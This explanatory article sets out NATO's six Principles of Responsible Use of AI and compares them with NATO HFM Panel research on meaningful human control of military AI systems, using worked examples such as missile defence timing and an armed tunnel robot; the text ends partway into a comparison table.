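# NATO's AI principles and its research on human control of military AI

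## The six principles and the Human Factors and Medicine Panel

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is a military alliance of 32 countries in Europe and North America, which it calls Allies. In October 2021 it adopted its first strategy for artificial intelligence (AI), which contains six Principles of Responsible Use. The principles are political commitments about how NATO and the Allies will develop and use AI in defence.

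Scientists from member and partner countries meet under the Human Factors and Medicine (HFM) Panel of NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO). Some of them had already been studying a related problem, meaningful human control, which means that people can make informed choices in enough time to influence what an AI-based system does. Governments agreed the principles, whereas the scientists publish findings and advice that no government has to follow.

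### The 2021 strategy

Defence ministers agreed the strategy on 21 October 2021, and NATO (2021) announced it with a link to a summary. The full text is not public, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit research group, pointed out when it reviewed the summary. In a 2024 document, NATO described the 2021 strategy as having four aims and six "Outcomes", but the public summary has no list of outcomes. Outsiders can judge how firm the principles are only from the summary, and the full text may qualify or sharpen them.

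In that summary NATO gives the four aims, which are:

- to give NATO and Allies a foundation for leading by example and encouraging responsible development and use of AI;
- to speed up the adoption of AI and make it routine, while helping Allied forces and equipment work together;
- to protect and monitor Allied AI technology and the ability to innovate, which includes putting the principles into practice;
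- to identify and guard against malicious use of AI by states and others.

The strategy is thus as much a plan for adopting AI as a set of limits on it. Putting the principles into practice appears only once in the list, as an example of a security policy matter.

### The six principles

Allies and NATO commit to all six principles for any AI application they "develop and consider for deployment". The wording is short, and much of its meaning depends on single words.

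Under the first principle, lawfulness, NATO and Allies will develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law, including international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) and human rights law, "as applicable". That qualifier matters because members have different legal obligations. The United States and Türkiye, for example, have not ratified Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty with detailed rules on protecting civilians from attack. Governments also disagree about how far human rights law applies on battlefields abroad, and the qualifier lets each keep its position. The principle creates no new law, so any use of AI that breaches it would already be unlawful.

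Under responsibility and accountability, Allies promise "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and add that "clear human responsibility shall apply". The second promise is firmer because it has no qualifier and is the only place in the six principles where the drafters wrote "shall" instead of "will". But it doesn't specify whether the responsible human is the commander who ordered a mission, the operator who watched the screen, the engineer who set a detection threshold or the official who bought the system. Responsibility also doesn't guarantee control. A superior can formally make an operator responsible for a system, but the operator controls it only with enough time and information to change what it does.

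The principle of explainability and traceability means that AI applications will be "appropriately understandable and transparent". Review methods, sources and procedures are meant to help with this, along with verification, assessment and validation by NATO, member countries or both. Whether an application is understandable depends on who needs to understand it. An operator with ten seconds to accept or reject a suggested target needs a different explanation from an investigator who reconstructs the decision a month later, and a system could serve one well and the other badly. The summary does not define traceability, but its mention of sources and procedures suggests a trail of records that a reviewer could follow.

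The commitment on reliability is more concrete. Each application will have "explicit, well-defined use cases", and NATO or national authorities will test its safety, security and robustness within those use cases throughout its life cycle, partly through established certification procedures. The principle does not use the word "appropriate", but it leaves room for judgment about how broadly to define a use case and, because it sets no threshold, about what counts as a pass. Defining a use case narrowly makes the test results more informative, but they are then of little help in predicting how the system will perform when a unit uses it for another purpose.

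Governability is the principle closest to the subject of the HFM research. Under it, Allies will develop and use AI applications according to their intended functions. The applications will allow for "appropriate human-machine interaction", for detecting and avoiding unintended consequences, and for steps such as disengaging or deactivating a system that shows unintended behaviour. These requirements apply to the system and do not ensure that an operator has the time or training to use these capabilities. The principle also does not specify that a person, rather than an automatic safeguard, must switch the system off. The phrase "human control" does not appear in the summary.

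Under the last principle, bias mitigation, NATO promises "proactive steps" to minimise unintended bias in AI applications and data sets. The word "minimise" implies that some bias will remain. The principle does not address bias that designers choose, such as tuning a sensor to raise false alarms rather than miss an incoming missile. Elsewhere in the summary, NATO mentions biases against individual traits such as gender and ethnicity, so the principle clearly covers these. The phrase "any unintended bias" would also cover a vehicle classifier that does badly in snow because its makers trained it on desert images, though NATO gives no such example.

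The word "appropriate" or "appropriately" occurs in three of the six principles: responsibility, explainability and governability. These three deal most directly with the people around the machine, including what they are responsible for, what they understand and what they can do about it. What counts as appropriate in these principles is partly an empirical question about human attention, workload and training.

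Some of the vagueness is deliberate. NATO calls the principles a "baseline" and a foundation for more detailed best practices, which it expects its AI test centres to help develop. Countries may go further, and NATO notes that some Allies already had their own principles. NATO's principles "do not affect or supersede" existing national and international obligations, so no government can use them to justify ignoring a treaty or its own stricter rules.

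The principles apply to every type of AI application throughout its life, from design and purchase to use and later updates. NATO promises "appropriate" risk or impact assessments before it deploys any application. The summary contains no penalty for a member that does not follow the principles.

### The STO and its panels

The STO is a subsidiary body of the North Atlantic Council, NATO's top political decision-making body. It reports to the Council through the alliance's senior military committee and its conference of national armaments directors, according to *CPoW 2024*, the public edition of the STO's Collaborative Programme of Work. A board of senior defence science officials from the member countries governs the STO. The programme makes up most of the STO's work. About 5,000 scientists, engineers and analysts from governments, armed forces, companies and universities take part, and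 343 activities were under way on 1 January 2024.

Panels run these activities, each in its own field. The HFM Panel covers the health, protection, well-being and performance of people in military operations, and much of its work is medical. The 2024 list includes its task groups on heat illness, human control of AI and mental fatigue. One of the Panel's four main interests is "human-autonomy teaming", in which people and autonomous machines share the tasks of a mission. The others are combat casualty care, defence against chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and cognitive warfare, which includes propaganda and deception.

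Other STO panels also work on the subjects that the principles cover. The Information Systems Technology Panel, for example, started a task group on AI assurance and security in 2024 and had a smaller team on explainable AI in decision support.

Member and partner countries fund and staff the collaborative programme. The office near Paris that supports the panels does no research of its own, according to NATO STO's *NATO Science and Technology Organization (2022 CPoW Report)*. It provides the forum, and countries decide what to bring to it. VTÚ's *Navrhy novych aktivit NATO STO podzim 2024* (2024), a notice of proposed activities from the Czech military research institute, warns that the STO is not a grant agency and that NATO, with rare exceptions, does not cover participants' costs. Countries join because they gain more than they contribute. The United Kingdom takes part in some 70% of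 the programme and has estimated its return at about ten to one.

Anyone in the network, a member country or a NATO body can suggest a topic. At least four countries must support it, and the panel must endorse it unanimously. For a full activity, the STO's board then has two weeks to object, and the activity is approved if it doesn't. An STO study therefore exists because several governments were willing to lend people to it, and NATO itself may not have asked for it.

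The activities in this story take four forms:

- An exploratory team is a pilot study. It works out whether a topic deserves a larger effort and drafts the proposal if so. The panel can approve one without the board. It lasts a year at most, as Er explained in a letter passing on a 2019 notice from the Turkish defence ministry.
- A research task group does the sustained work. Researchers from several countries take on a specific problem for up to three years, sometimes with field trials, and publish their findings, usually as a technical report.
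- A workshop brings together a small number of invited experts, generally no more than 30, for two or three days.
- A symposium is a conference of three or four days for more than 100 people, with keynote speeches, talks and posters.

The published proceedings of workshops and symposia collect papers by separate authors, so a claim in one paper carries less collective weight than a task group's joint conclusion.

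None of these publications is NATO policy. The STO's chief scientist gathered a decade of its AI research into the *NATO Chief Scientist Report* of August 2022, in the hope of guiding NATO and its members. The report carries a notice that its contents do not represent the official position of NATO or any government. Individual papers carry similar notices. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a symposium paper that draws on the HFM task group's work, has a disclaimer that it is not UK Ministry of Defence policy. A finding becomes a rule only if someone with authority in NATO or a national ministry adopts it.

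### How the two lines of work unfolded

| Date | Research under the HFM Panel | NATO policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before the task group | Exploratory team HFM-ET-178 | |
| By 12 February 2020 | Task group HFM-330 holds its kick-off meeting near Paris | |
| 21 October 2021 | | Defence ministers agree the AI strategy and its six principles |
| 25 to 27 October 2021 | Workshop HFM-322 in Berlin | |
| 13 October 2022 | | NATO publishes its summary of the new Data and AI Review Board |
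| July 2024 | | NATO revises the strategy |
| 2024 (from the STO's programme for that year) | Symposium HFM-377 | |
| December 2025 | HFM-330 final report, released on 14 January 2026 | |

HFM-330, "Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control over AI-based Systems", is the central group in this line of research. The University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *New NATO working group on controllability of intelligent systems* (2020) reports its launch with scientists from the United States, Germany, Britain, France, the Netherlands and Sweden, which was then a partner country and joined NATO in 2024. The group examined how a soldier who acts responsibly can exert meaningful control over highly automated armed systems. It ran longer than the usual three years. The symposium paper on human involvement gives the length of its work as four years, and the STO still listed it in 2024.

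HFM-330 kicked off some 20 months before ministers agreed the principles, and NATO was still describing the strategy as unfinished after its Brussels summit of June 2021. HFM-330 was therefore not set up to put the principles into practice. Nor was the Berlin workshop, although it opened four days after the ministers' decision. A workshop needs the backing of four countries, the panel's unanimous approval and the board's consent, and the HFM Panel normally meets only twice a year, so the organisers must have planned it well before the decision.

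The dates do not rule out a connection between the two efforts. In 2019 Allied leaders agreed to focus on seven emerging technologies, including AI and autonomy, and that decision may have encouraged both. NATO credits the principles to "Allied approaches" and work in international forums, and the public summary does not mention the STO or the HFM Panel.

After 2021, NATO's work on the principles and its research on human control continued in parallel. NATO (2022) presented the Data and AI Review Board as a forum for Allies that would help put the principles into practice. The HFM-377 symposium extended the research on human control to information warfare and drew 180 participants from 28 countries, according to NATO STO's *Meaningful Human Control in Information Warfare*. That executive summary is undated, so the year in the table comes from the STO's programme.

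The task group's final report, NATO STO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, is dated December 2025 and was released on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. The principles were four years old by then, and the report's introductory chapter has a section on how meaningful human control relates to them. A list from the Turkish Ministry of National Defence includes a successor to this research, an exploratory team on control stations and how to assess meaningful human control in critical tasks. The team was planned from 2025 and is shared with the Information Systems Technology Panel.

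## How HFM researchers define and test human control

Campaigners at Article 36, a British non-profit that works on the harm weapons do, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in debates about autonomous weapons, and diplomats at the United Nations have argued for years over what it means. The HFM researchers wanted a concept that engineers could design for and testers could check. They wrote a working description of control, divided it into six dimensions and then drafted system requirements for each.

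### The working description and the six dimensions

HFM-330's working description of human control requires that people can "influence" a system through timely, informed choices, to bring about effects they want or prevent ones they don't, whether immediate or later. Michael Boardman and David McNeish, of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, give the wording in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*. An earlier version, by Boardman and a colleague, mentioned only "the best possible operational outcomes". Because the newer wording includes prevention, an operator who can only stop the machine can still have some control over it.

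"Influence" is a weak word for defining control, because a passenger who shouts at a driver influences the car without controlling it. *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) defines control more strictly, as having enough influence to keep a situation in, or move it to, a state that the controller prefers. Six of the chapter's ten authors belonged to HFM-330, so the group knew the difference. Its own description relies on the clause about producing or preventing an effect to specify how much influence counts as control.

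The six dimensions are older than the description. The exploratory team HFM-ET-178 devised them to make the term less ambiguous:

- freedom of choice, or how many of the possible courses of action are open to the user;
- ability to affect the system, either live or by setting limits on it beforehand;
- time to take in information, decide and act;
- understanding of the situation, accurate enough for an informed choice;
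- understanding of the system, including its current state, the quality of its information and the reasons for its recommendations;
- ability to predict how the system will behave in different circumstances.

Each dimension is a matter of degree. On a warship whose defence system can shoot down incoming missiles, an officer with a radar picture that lags by ten seconds understands the situation less well than one with a live picture, but far better than one with none. The amount of control can also change while the machine stays the same, because a faster missile leaves the officer less time. Improving one dimension can also reduce another. For example, a screen that explains every recommendation improves the officer's understanding but takes seconds to read. Nobody can therefore say whether a system is under human control until someone has set a minimum for each dimension.

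### Real-time and prior control

Most discussion of human control is about an operator who watches a system and steps in when necessary, which specialists call being "on the loop". Boardman and McNeish give four circumstances in which this real-time control may be impossible. An enemy or bad weather may cut communications. The system may have to respond faster than a person can, as in defending a ship or base against a missile at close range. There may be more machines than the available people can supervise, or more information than they can absorb.

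The remaining option is prior control, in which commanders decide in advance where, when and for how long a system may operate and which actions it may take. They can also programme responses to specific events and set conditions under which it must abort. Boardman and McNeish add that for this control to be meaningful, planners have to allow for the moral and legal contingencies that might arise once the system is running, since nobody will be there to deal with them.

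In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023), another member of HFM-330, proposes "advance control directives", modelled on the instructions that patients leave for doctors in case they can no longer speak for themselves. People would rehearse the operation in simulation and authorise the system's actions before the operation begins. Planners might slow down the simulation of a fast engagement, or speed up that of a dull patrol, since research on boredom and attention shows that people lose attention when little happens.

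Flemisch and colleagues borrow an argument from philosophy to explain why a decision made hours earlier can count as control. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash when it happens, but we still blame the driver for choosing to drink, knowing they would have to drive home. Likewise, a commander who activates a weapon can be responsible for what it does in the seconds when no one could have stopped it.

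That argument supports responsibility better than it supports control, and Flemisch and colleagues recognize this problem. They compare prior control to forecasting the motion of a chaotic pendulum, whose mechanics are fully known but which soon becomes practically impossible to predict. As the interval grows and the surroundings get more complicated, most people would eventually stop calling it control. Confining a weapon to a defined area helps, but they doubt this would be enough if a law required control to be meaningful and not merely effective.

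### From policy to debrief

People can exercise or lose control over a system before it is used. For example, if the designers leave out an abort button, an officer cannot use one later. HFM-330 therefore spread the work of control over six stages of a system's life.

Human control begins with law, policy, doctrine and organisational culture, where decisions by politicians and military leaders constrain every later stage. The next stage is design and development, when engineers write the requirements and divide tasks between person and machine. Boardman and McNeish think this stage may affect the human role most for that reason. They also cite the philosopher Steven Umbrello, who suggests that control over design is more stringent than control during use, since an operator on the loop may not understand why the system behaves as it does.

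Testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) usually checks whether a system meets its requirements and complies with the law. HFM-330 proposes that testers also assess the human role, across every intended use and in combination with other systems. For example, a ship's officer might manage one defence system comfortably but lose track once it starts exchanging targets with three others.

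The next stage is training, rehearsal and mission planning, in which operators and commanders learn what the system can and cannot do in the place where they will use it. During the mission they monitor the system and intervene, or rely on the limits they have set. The debrief covers how people actually used the system as well as how the technology performed, and they must have a way to report a loss of control. Boardman and McNeish want these reviews to continue throughout the system's life, especially after engineers retrain the model or a unit takes the system somewhere new.

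The stages form a cycle. A change of policy or terrain can send a system back to design and testing, perhaps quickly and in the field. Boardman and McNeish leave two problems for future work. One is how to reassess human control that quickly during an operation. The other is that people may control each system individually and still lose control of the systems combined.

### Requirements with blanks

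HFM-330 drafted example requirements to make the dimensions usable in design and testing. Each one begins with what the system "SHALL" provide to an appropriately trained person, and square brackets mark the criteria that each project must fill in. The table shortens these requirements and adds a last column, not from HFM-330, with examples of what a tester might measure.

| Dimension | What the system must provide | Possible measure |
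|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | [Sufficient freedom of choice] to affect its behaviour | No obvious unit |
| Ability to affect the system | [Sufficient functionality] to affect its behaviour, and a means of limiting its effects, for example by time, area or permitted action | Share of test scenarios in which the operator manages to stop or redirect it |
| Time to decide | [Sufficient time] to understand, predict, decide and act | Seconds |
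| Understanding of the situation | Information for a [sufficiently accurate] picture of the present, and of the likely future while the system acts unsupervised | Correct answers when the tester freezes a simulation and asks what is happening |
| Understanding of the system | Information for a [sufficiently accurate] picture of its state | Correct answers about the system at the same pause |
| Ability to predict | Information to predict its behaviour with [sufficient accuracy], and realistic training environments | Share of the system's next actions that the operator forecasts correctly |

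In a footnote, Boardman and McNeish define a requirement as a statement that is unambiguous and testable or measurable. By that standard, these drafts are not requirements until someone fills in the brackets. The phrase "appropriately trained" is outside the brackets but is just as vague. Boardman and McNeish expect many of the acceptance tests to involve real users working with the system, live or in simulation, but they report no project that has run such a test.

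Time is the easiest blank to fill. In missile defence, for example, a project can calculate how much time the officer has. Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that a warship's radar picks up a missile 24 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second. It will hit in 80 seconds. The system needs 5 seconds to identify it and must fire at least 20 seconds before impact, which leaves the officer 55 seconds.

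The project has to decide how much time is sufficient for the five things that the draft requirement says the officer has to do. Suppose that in simulator trials a typical officer takes 30 seconds: 10 to understand the situation, 5 to check the system's state, 5 to predict what it will do, 8 to decide and 2 to act. Half of the officers take longer, so the project sets the requirement at 45 seconds, by which time 95% of them have finished. The system passes because it gives the officer 10 seconds more than that.

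It fails if two such missiles arrive together and the officer has to deal with them in turn, which takes 90 seconds at 45 seconds each. It also fails against a single missile travelling at 900 metres per second, which arrives in under 27 seconds and leaves the officer less than 2 seconds after the same deductions.

A project team under pressure could write "1.5 seconds" in the brackets and pass the test, even though that gives the officer enough time to press a button but not to make an informed choice. The number has to be based on trials of how much time people need, rather than on whatever time is available in the engagement.

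The ship needs prior control against the fast missile. The captain might authorise the system to fire without approval for two hours, in one sector, at anything low and faster than 600 metres per second, expecting no friendly aircraft to fly there. The time requirement now applies to the planning, and the requirement about the likely future situation matters more. If a friendly jet enters the sector after 70 minutes, the captain's prediction was wrong. The ship then relies on the speed threshold to exclude the jet, or on someone noticing it in time to suspend the authorisation. People therefore keep some real-time control over the permission to fire, though not over each shot.

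### Calibrated trust

The 45 seconds help only if the officer uses them well. Even though that is enough time, an officer who has seen the system get 200 targets right in a row may approve the next after 3 seconds, and one who distrusts the system may still be checking when the missile hits.

Flemisch and colleagues therefore make calibrated trust one of the conditions of control, along with good awareness of the situation and a workload neither too high nor too low. Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system as much as its performance in the current situation justifies. Suppose the ship's system identifies 98 of 100 targets correctly over open sea but only 70 of 100 near a civilian air route (again, illustrative numbers). An officer who knows only the average will check its recommendations equally hard in both places, wasting effort over open sea and missing errors near the air route.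 To calibrate, the officer must know where the system performs badly, recognise when the ship is in such a place, and have time to act on it. Boardman and McNeish look to the interface to help with this, because it is where users see what the system is doing and learn how it behaves.

Real-world evidence of what goes wrong comes from cars. Flemisch and colleagues describe an "unsafe valley" of automation, in which a car does enough of the driving for people to relax but still needs their full attention. They place Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes while the driver remains responsible, in this valley. A driver died using it soon after some of them first published the idea. In 2018 an Uber test car with a safety driver on board killed a pedestrian, and the driver's complacency was central to the investigation. Such accidents show that putting a person in the seat with the power to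 intervene is not enough, though they do not measure how common misplaced trust is, and a naval crew differs from a lone driver.

Speed makes calibration harder. A machine usually reaches its answer before the person does, and Flemisch and colleagues warn that the person may be tempted to simply follow it.

### The final report and the bow-tie model

HFM-330's final report treats control as part of a socio-technical system made up of a machine and the people, organisations and procedures around it. In this view, no component provides control by itself. The group identified 17 candidate methods for securing control, from design guidelines to measures of situational awareness and training for organisations. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, the researchers stress that there is no universal solution and hope that the methods will be a starting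 point for further research. A project therefore still has to choose among the methods and find out whether its choice works.

The group presents a "holistic bow-tie model" to show how the methods fit together. Flemisch and colleagues had set out a model of that name in their 2024 chapter, which they credit partly to discussions within HFM-330. Safety engineers in the chemical industry draw bow-tie diagrams to analyse accidents. They put the dangerous event in the middle, everything that could lead to it on the left, and everything that could limit the damage on the right. Flemisch and colleagues use the same shape to design systems as well as investigate failures.

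They also change the diagram by nesting it in levels. The human-machine system, such as the officer and the missile defence, is at the centre. The levels around it are the system of systems (the fleet's linked radars and weapons), the organisation, society and the Earth, with a box for space beyond. Physical, cognitive, ethical and legal layers cut across all of them. For the warship, rules of engagement start on the left at the level of society and the navy, pass through training and software, and reach the officer at the moment of firing. The debrief, an inquiry and possibly a court are on the right.

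Flemisch and colleagues justify a global view with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading bots helped make stock markets plunge too fast for people to manage. Militaries whose automated systems react to each other might produce a "flash war" in the same way, and studying one operator at one screen would not reveal that risk. Including space is harder to defend. The chapter suggests drawing the boundary where analysts expect no further substantial effects, but it also includes space, largely because humans explore.

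The model is useful as a checklist because it makes a designer ask which decisions, made years earlier and far from the ship, will determine what the officer can do. It does not measure anything. Flemisch and colleagues call it a rough mind map and write that it will have to be proven in use.

### Is the concept too vague for policy?

Critics have long complained that nobody knows what meaningful human control includes. Kwik (2022), a lawyer at the University of Amsterdam, argues in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* that this lack of clarity limits the concept's value for making policy or law, and several governments have told the UN much the same. The terms also vary. Boardman and McNeish collected those in use for autonomous weapons and found five adjectives, from "meaningful" to "sufficient", attached to nine nouns, from "control" to "judgment", which allows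 45 different phrases for roughly one idea. Kwik wants to keep the concept and tries in the article to make it practicable.

Part of the complaint is about content, and the six dimensions answer that part well. Two officials who disagree about whether a system is under human control can now use them to find out whether they disagree about time, understanding or something else. In the warship example, one such disagreement could be expressed as a calculation.

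The researchers have not settled all of their terms. Flemisch and colleagues use "indirect control" as another name for prior control. In its final report, NATO STO separates the two, with one heading for when people exercise control and another for whether it is direct or indirect. Flemisch and colleagues also doubt that meaningful human control can be strictly defined, and would treat it as a "family concept", a cluster of related features that designers have to balance. Engineers can work with such a concept, but it is much less useful to a treaty lawyer who needs to determine whether a state has broken a rule.

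The brackets do not resolve the rest of the complaint, which is about quantity. "Sufficient time" is no clearer than "meaningful control" until someone supplies a number, and freedom of choice may be impossible to quantify. Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) write in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control* that it remains unclear how to turn the concept into concrete, verifiable requirements. Van Diggelen was a member of HFM-330. The NATO Science and Technology Organization's summary of the HFM-377 symposium likewise calls for robust ways to measure human control.

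Leaving the numbers to each project makes sense for procurement, because a missile defence system and a logistics planner need different ones, but it works less well for an alliance. Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, points out that two allies may operate the same chain of sensors and weapons with different national thresholds for permitting a lethal action. Nobody has settled whose threshold then applies, or who is accountable if the allies disagree. Oktenli proposes that each state declare its threshold in machine-readable form before the allies field a shared system. Governments could still set different thresholds, but they would know before an attack if, for example, one required 45 seconds of human review and another required none.

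## Comparing the research with each of the six principles

HFM researchers have linked their work to NATO's principles in only a few places, mostly in passing. HFM-330's final report has a section titled "How MHC Relates to the NATO Principles of Responsible AI" (MHC is meaningful human control) near the end of its introductory chapter. The section is less than two pages long, which leaves little room for a detailed comparison.

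Boardman and McNeish treat the principles as one measure among many. They borrow a grid that sorts ways of overseeing military AI by layer (governance, socio-technical and technical) and by time (before, during and after deployment), and fill it with about three dozen examples. They place "NATO ethical principles" in the governance layer before deployment, together with international humanitarian law and national AI policies. But NATO applies the principles throughout a system's life, and much of the work of carrying them out, such as training operators and analysing incidents, would fall elsewhere in the grid.

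Jurriaan van Diggelen, a member of HFM-330, has chaired several NATO groups on human control. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, he writes that ethical principles for military AI require moral decisions to be under meaningful human control, and he offers methods for putting that into practice. Other sets of principles may require this, but NATO's public summary never mentions human control.

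None of these links covers the principles one by one. The matches below come from comparing the texts, except where a named author makes the connection.

### Governability

Governability overlaps most with the research because it concerns what people can do about a system that is already running. The broadest of NATO's three demands under this principle, "appropriate human-machine interaction", could cover all six of HFM-330's dimensions of control. Another is the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, which requires an operator to understand the situation and the system and predict what the system will do next. The third is the ability to disengage or deactivate the system, so the operator must be able to affect it.

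A system with a stop button meets the demand that it can be deactivated, even if its operator has only one second to press the button. HFM-330's draft requirements would also require the project team to specify how many seconds are enough.

"Disengagement" is harder to define when only prior control is possible, because nobody can switch the system off if the enemy has jammed the radio link. NATO's wording allows for an automatic safeguard, such as a preset condition for aborting the mission. But the principle concerns systems that "demonstrate unintended behaviour". Software must detect such behaviour before it can react, and designers can write abort rules only for failures they have thought of.

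Limits on time and area avoid this problem because they apply whether or not anything has gone wrong. For example, a patrol drone might be set to land if it receives no signal from its operator for ten minutes. If it loses contact and starts following the wrong vehicle, it can continue for ten minutes at most, even if neither the operator nor the software detects the mistake. Under prior control, disengagement therefore largely means that people decide beforehand how long an error can last.

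They also have to decide what the system does when it stops. A drone can land, but a warship that switches off its missile defence during an attack has no protection. HFM-330's working description of control covers this case better than the principle does, because it includes preventing future undesired effects as well as immediate ones.

Evidence on how well people exercise prior control is limited. Devitt points out that simulation studies of human attention and action have mostly been run in real time, so they reveal more about an officer watching a screen than about a planner setting limits the night before.

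### Responsibility and accountability

A ministry can easily, if only formally, keep NATO's promise that "clear human responsibility shall apply" by writing an operator's name or rank into the orders for every system it owns.

HFM researchers Boardman and McNeish take the term "nominal human control" from the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Under such control, an organisation includes a person mainly to satisfy a policy, and that person lacks the time, understanding or means to change what the system does. They argue that such a person could not be responsible for the results.

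The organisation may still blame them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

NATO's principle could even encourage this, because it requires a clearly responsible human and the operator is the easiest one to identify. On the warship in the previous section, the officer has less than two seconds to deal with the fastest missile. Naming that officer would meet the requirement, but the captain who authorised automatic fire and the project team that accepted such a short warning time had far more influence over the outcome.

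Britain's defence ministry has closed part of this gap. A 2022 ministry document, quoted by Boardman and McNeish, requires that human responsibility for an AI system rest on a clear account of how people control it and where that control ends. Under this rule, an official must describe what control the officer had in those two seconds before assigning responsibility for them. NATO's principle has no such condition, though its phrase "appropriate levels of judgment and care" would allow one.

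The HFM approach can also make it hard to hold anyone responsible. HFM-330 spread the work of control over a system's whole life, and its final report distinguishes single from distributed control. Boardman and McNeish likewise describe a complex network of people whose decisions affect a system. This is more realistic than blaming one operator, but when many people each have a little control, any of them can plausibly blame the others. Boardman and McNeish's grid includes a partial remedy, which is to apportion responsibility for a system's effects during deployment and record who holds it. Such a record could satisfy NATO's demand for clarity without attributing all control to one person.

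### Explainability and traceability

NATO combines explainability and traceability in one principle, although explainability helps the operator during the mission and traceability helps whoever reviews it afterwards. The six dimensions deal almost entirely with the operator's needs.

None of the dimensions concerns records. HFM-330's work covers them elsewhere, at the debrief stage, and Boardman and McNeish add reviews of past behaviour and analysis of serious incidents. Instructors can also use these records to teach future operators how a system behaves.

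*Context is Everything* (Meerveld and Lindelauf, 2025) compares the sea with space to show that the importance of each need depends on the mission. An underwater drone looking for mines works with noisy signals from moving water, marine life and ships, so it can only estimate the probability that an object is a mine. It often has to act at once. Its operators therefore need fail-safe mechanisms and confidence levels they can read quickly. A satellite operator avoiding a collision usually has hours or days, and can audit the calculations before and after the manoeuvre.

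The contrast is useful, but most of the difference comes from how much time is available, not from whether the system operates underwater or in space. There is plenty of time to audit a drone that maps the seabed for later analysis, but there might not be for a satellite under attack. HFM-330's dimension of time would therefore be a better guide than the domain to the right kind of explanation.

Good records can also make poor human control harder to notice. A log entry showing that an officer approved a target at 14:03:07 makes the decision traceable and looks like evidence of human judgment. If the recommendation appeared at 14:03:05, however, the officer had only two seconds to consider it, which is evidence that they exercised little judgment. Reviewers need both times, but NATO's principle does not specify what a record must contain.

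### Reliability

The reliability principle calls for testing a system within its defined use cases, and HFM-330 also calls for testing how people perform with it.

Testing a classifier alone can give a very different result from testing it together with the officer who uses it. Consider a made-up classifier that is wrong about 5 of every 100 targets. An officer with 45 seconds for each target catches 4 of the 5 errors and wrongly overrules 1 correct result, so the team makes 2 errors. An officer with 10 seconds catches only 1 of the 5 and wrongly overrules 3 correct results, so the team makes 7 errors, more than the classifier makes alone. A test of the classifier alone would show 95% accuracy in both cases.

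NATO's text does not rule out testing operators and software together. It refers to testing "capabilities", a word military planners often use for people, training and equipment together. NATO also commits to putting the principles into practice "across all lines of development", a planning term that normally covers personnel and training. A tester could cite both phrases to justify including operators in laboratory tests, but the wording would equally support testing only the software.

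The principle goes further than the dimensions on security. NATO uses the principle as grounds for protecting AI from manipulation and sabotage, and wants security audits that stress-test systems. Such attacks also threaten control, because an enemy who feeds false data to a sensor can give the operator a clear and convincing but false picture. HFM-330's draft requirements include a sufficiently accurate picture but do not mention an opponent trying to distort it.

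A narrow use case also helps operators because they have fewer situations to learn. Under NATO's wording, a new use would require defining a new use case, but the wording does not specify how soon testing must follow.

### Lawfulness

The HFM researchers mostly left legal questions to lawyers. The organisers of the 2021 Berlin workshop, HFM-322, chose not to duplicate legal and ethical work under way elsewhere. The researchers treat control as a means of complying with the law and do not claim that the law itself requires meaningful human control.

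Boardman and McNeish cite an earlier paper by Boardman and a colleague that sorts the reasons for control into two kinds. "Meaningful" control serves legal and ethical obligations, and "effective" control serves military performance. The same stop button may serve both purposes, but the distinction matters when they conflict, as when a pause to check for civilians gives the enemy time to escape.

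Control does not guarantee lawfulness, since a soldier with perfect control of a weapon can use it to commit a war crime. Nor does every lawful use require supervision. Software that schedules truck repairs unsupervised, for example, breaks no law of war. Control and lawfulness are most closely connected in attacks. For countries that have ratified it, Additional Protocol I of 1977 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Because this duty covers planners, it fits prior control well. The treaty also requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, which is much harder if nobody can reach the system.

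The lawfulness principle therefore gives a reason to want human control without specifying how much. Lawyers reviewing a new weapon could turn the six dimensions into questions, such as how a commander would learn that a target had changed and whether there would be time to act.

### Bias mitigation

Bias mitigation has the least in common with the dimensions, partly because "bias" has two meanings. NATO is concerned with unintended bias in AI applications and data. Human factors researchers also study automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. This is a failure of calibrated trust and can occur even with perfectly balanced data.

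The six dimensions barely address bias in data. An operator who understands the quality of a system's information might know about a weakness, but none of HFM-330's draft requirements mentions bias. Elsewhere, Boardman and McNeish include checks of training data and checks for possible bias among the tasks for developers and testers.

That is a sensible place for those checks, because operators would struggle to find this kind of bias. If a system mistakes farmers from one region for fighters slightly more often than farmers from elsewhere, an operator is likely to see each error as an isolated mistake, since the pattern appears only when somebody compares hundreds of cases.

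The principle covers bias in the "use" of AI, which might include automation bias, but NATO's emphasis on individual traits such as ethnicity suggests that the drafters meant a different kind of bias. Still, the two kinds make each other worse. An operator who trusts the system too much will pass on its errors about the farmers, while one who knows where it tends to fail may be able to stop those errors.

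### An armed robot in a tunnel

One scenario in this research, used at the Berlin workshop and summarised in HFM-330's final report, involves an armed ground robot in a tunnel. It shows how a system could satisfy the wording of all six principles and still leave its operator with poor control. The details that follow are invented for illustration.

A platoon sends the robot into a tunnel under a town to look for enemy fighters. Its operator, a corporal, watches the video from the entrance and can stop the robot at any time. After the second bend the radio link fails, as the platoon expected. The robot is allowed to continue for 30 minutes and fire at anyone it classifies as armed. Nobody in the platoon knows that some families have taken shelter at the far end, with a few tools and an old hunting rifle.

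| Principle | How the robot could satisfy the wording | What the corporal lacks |
|---|---|---|
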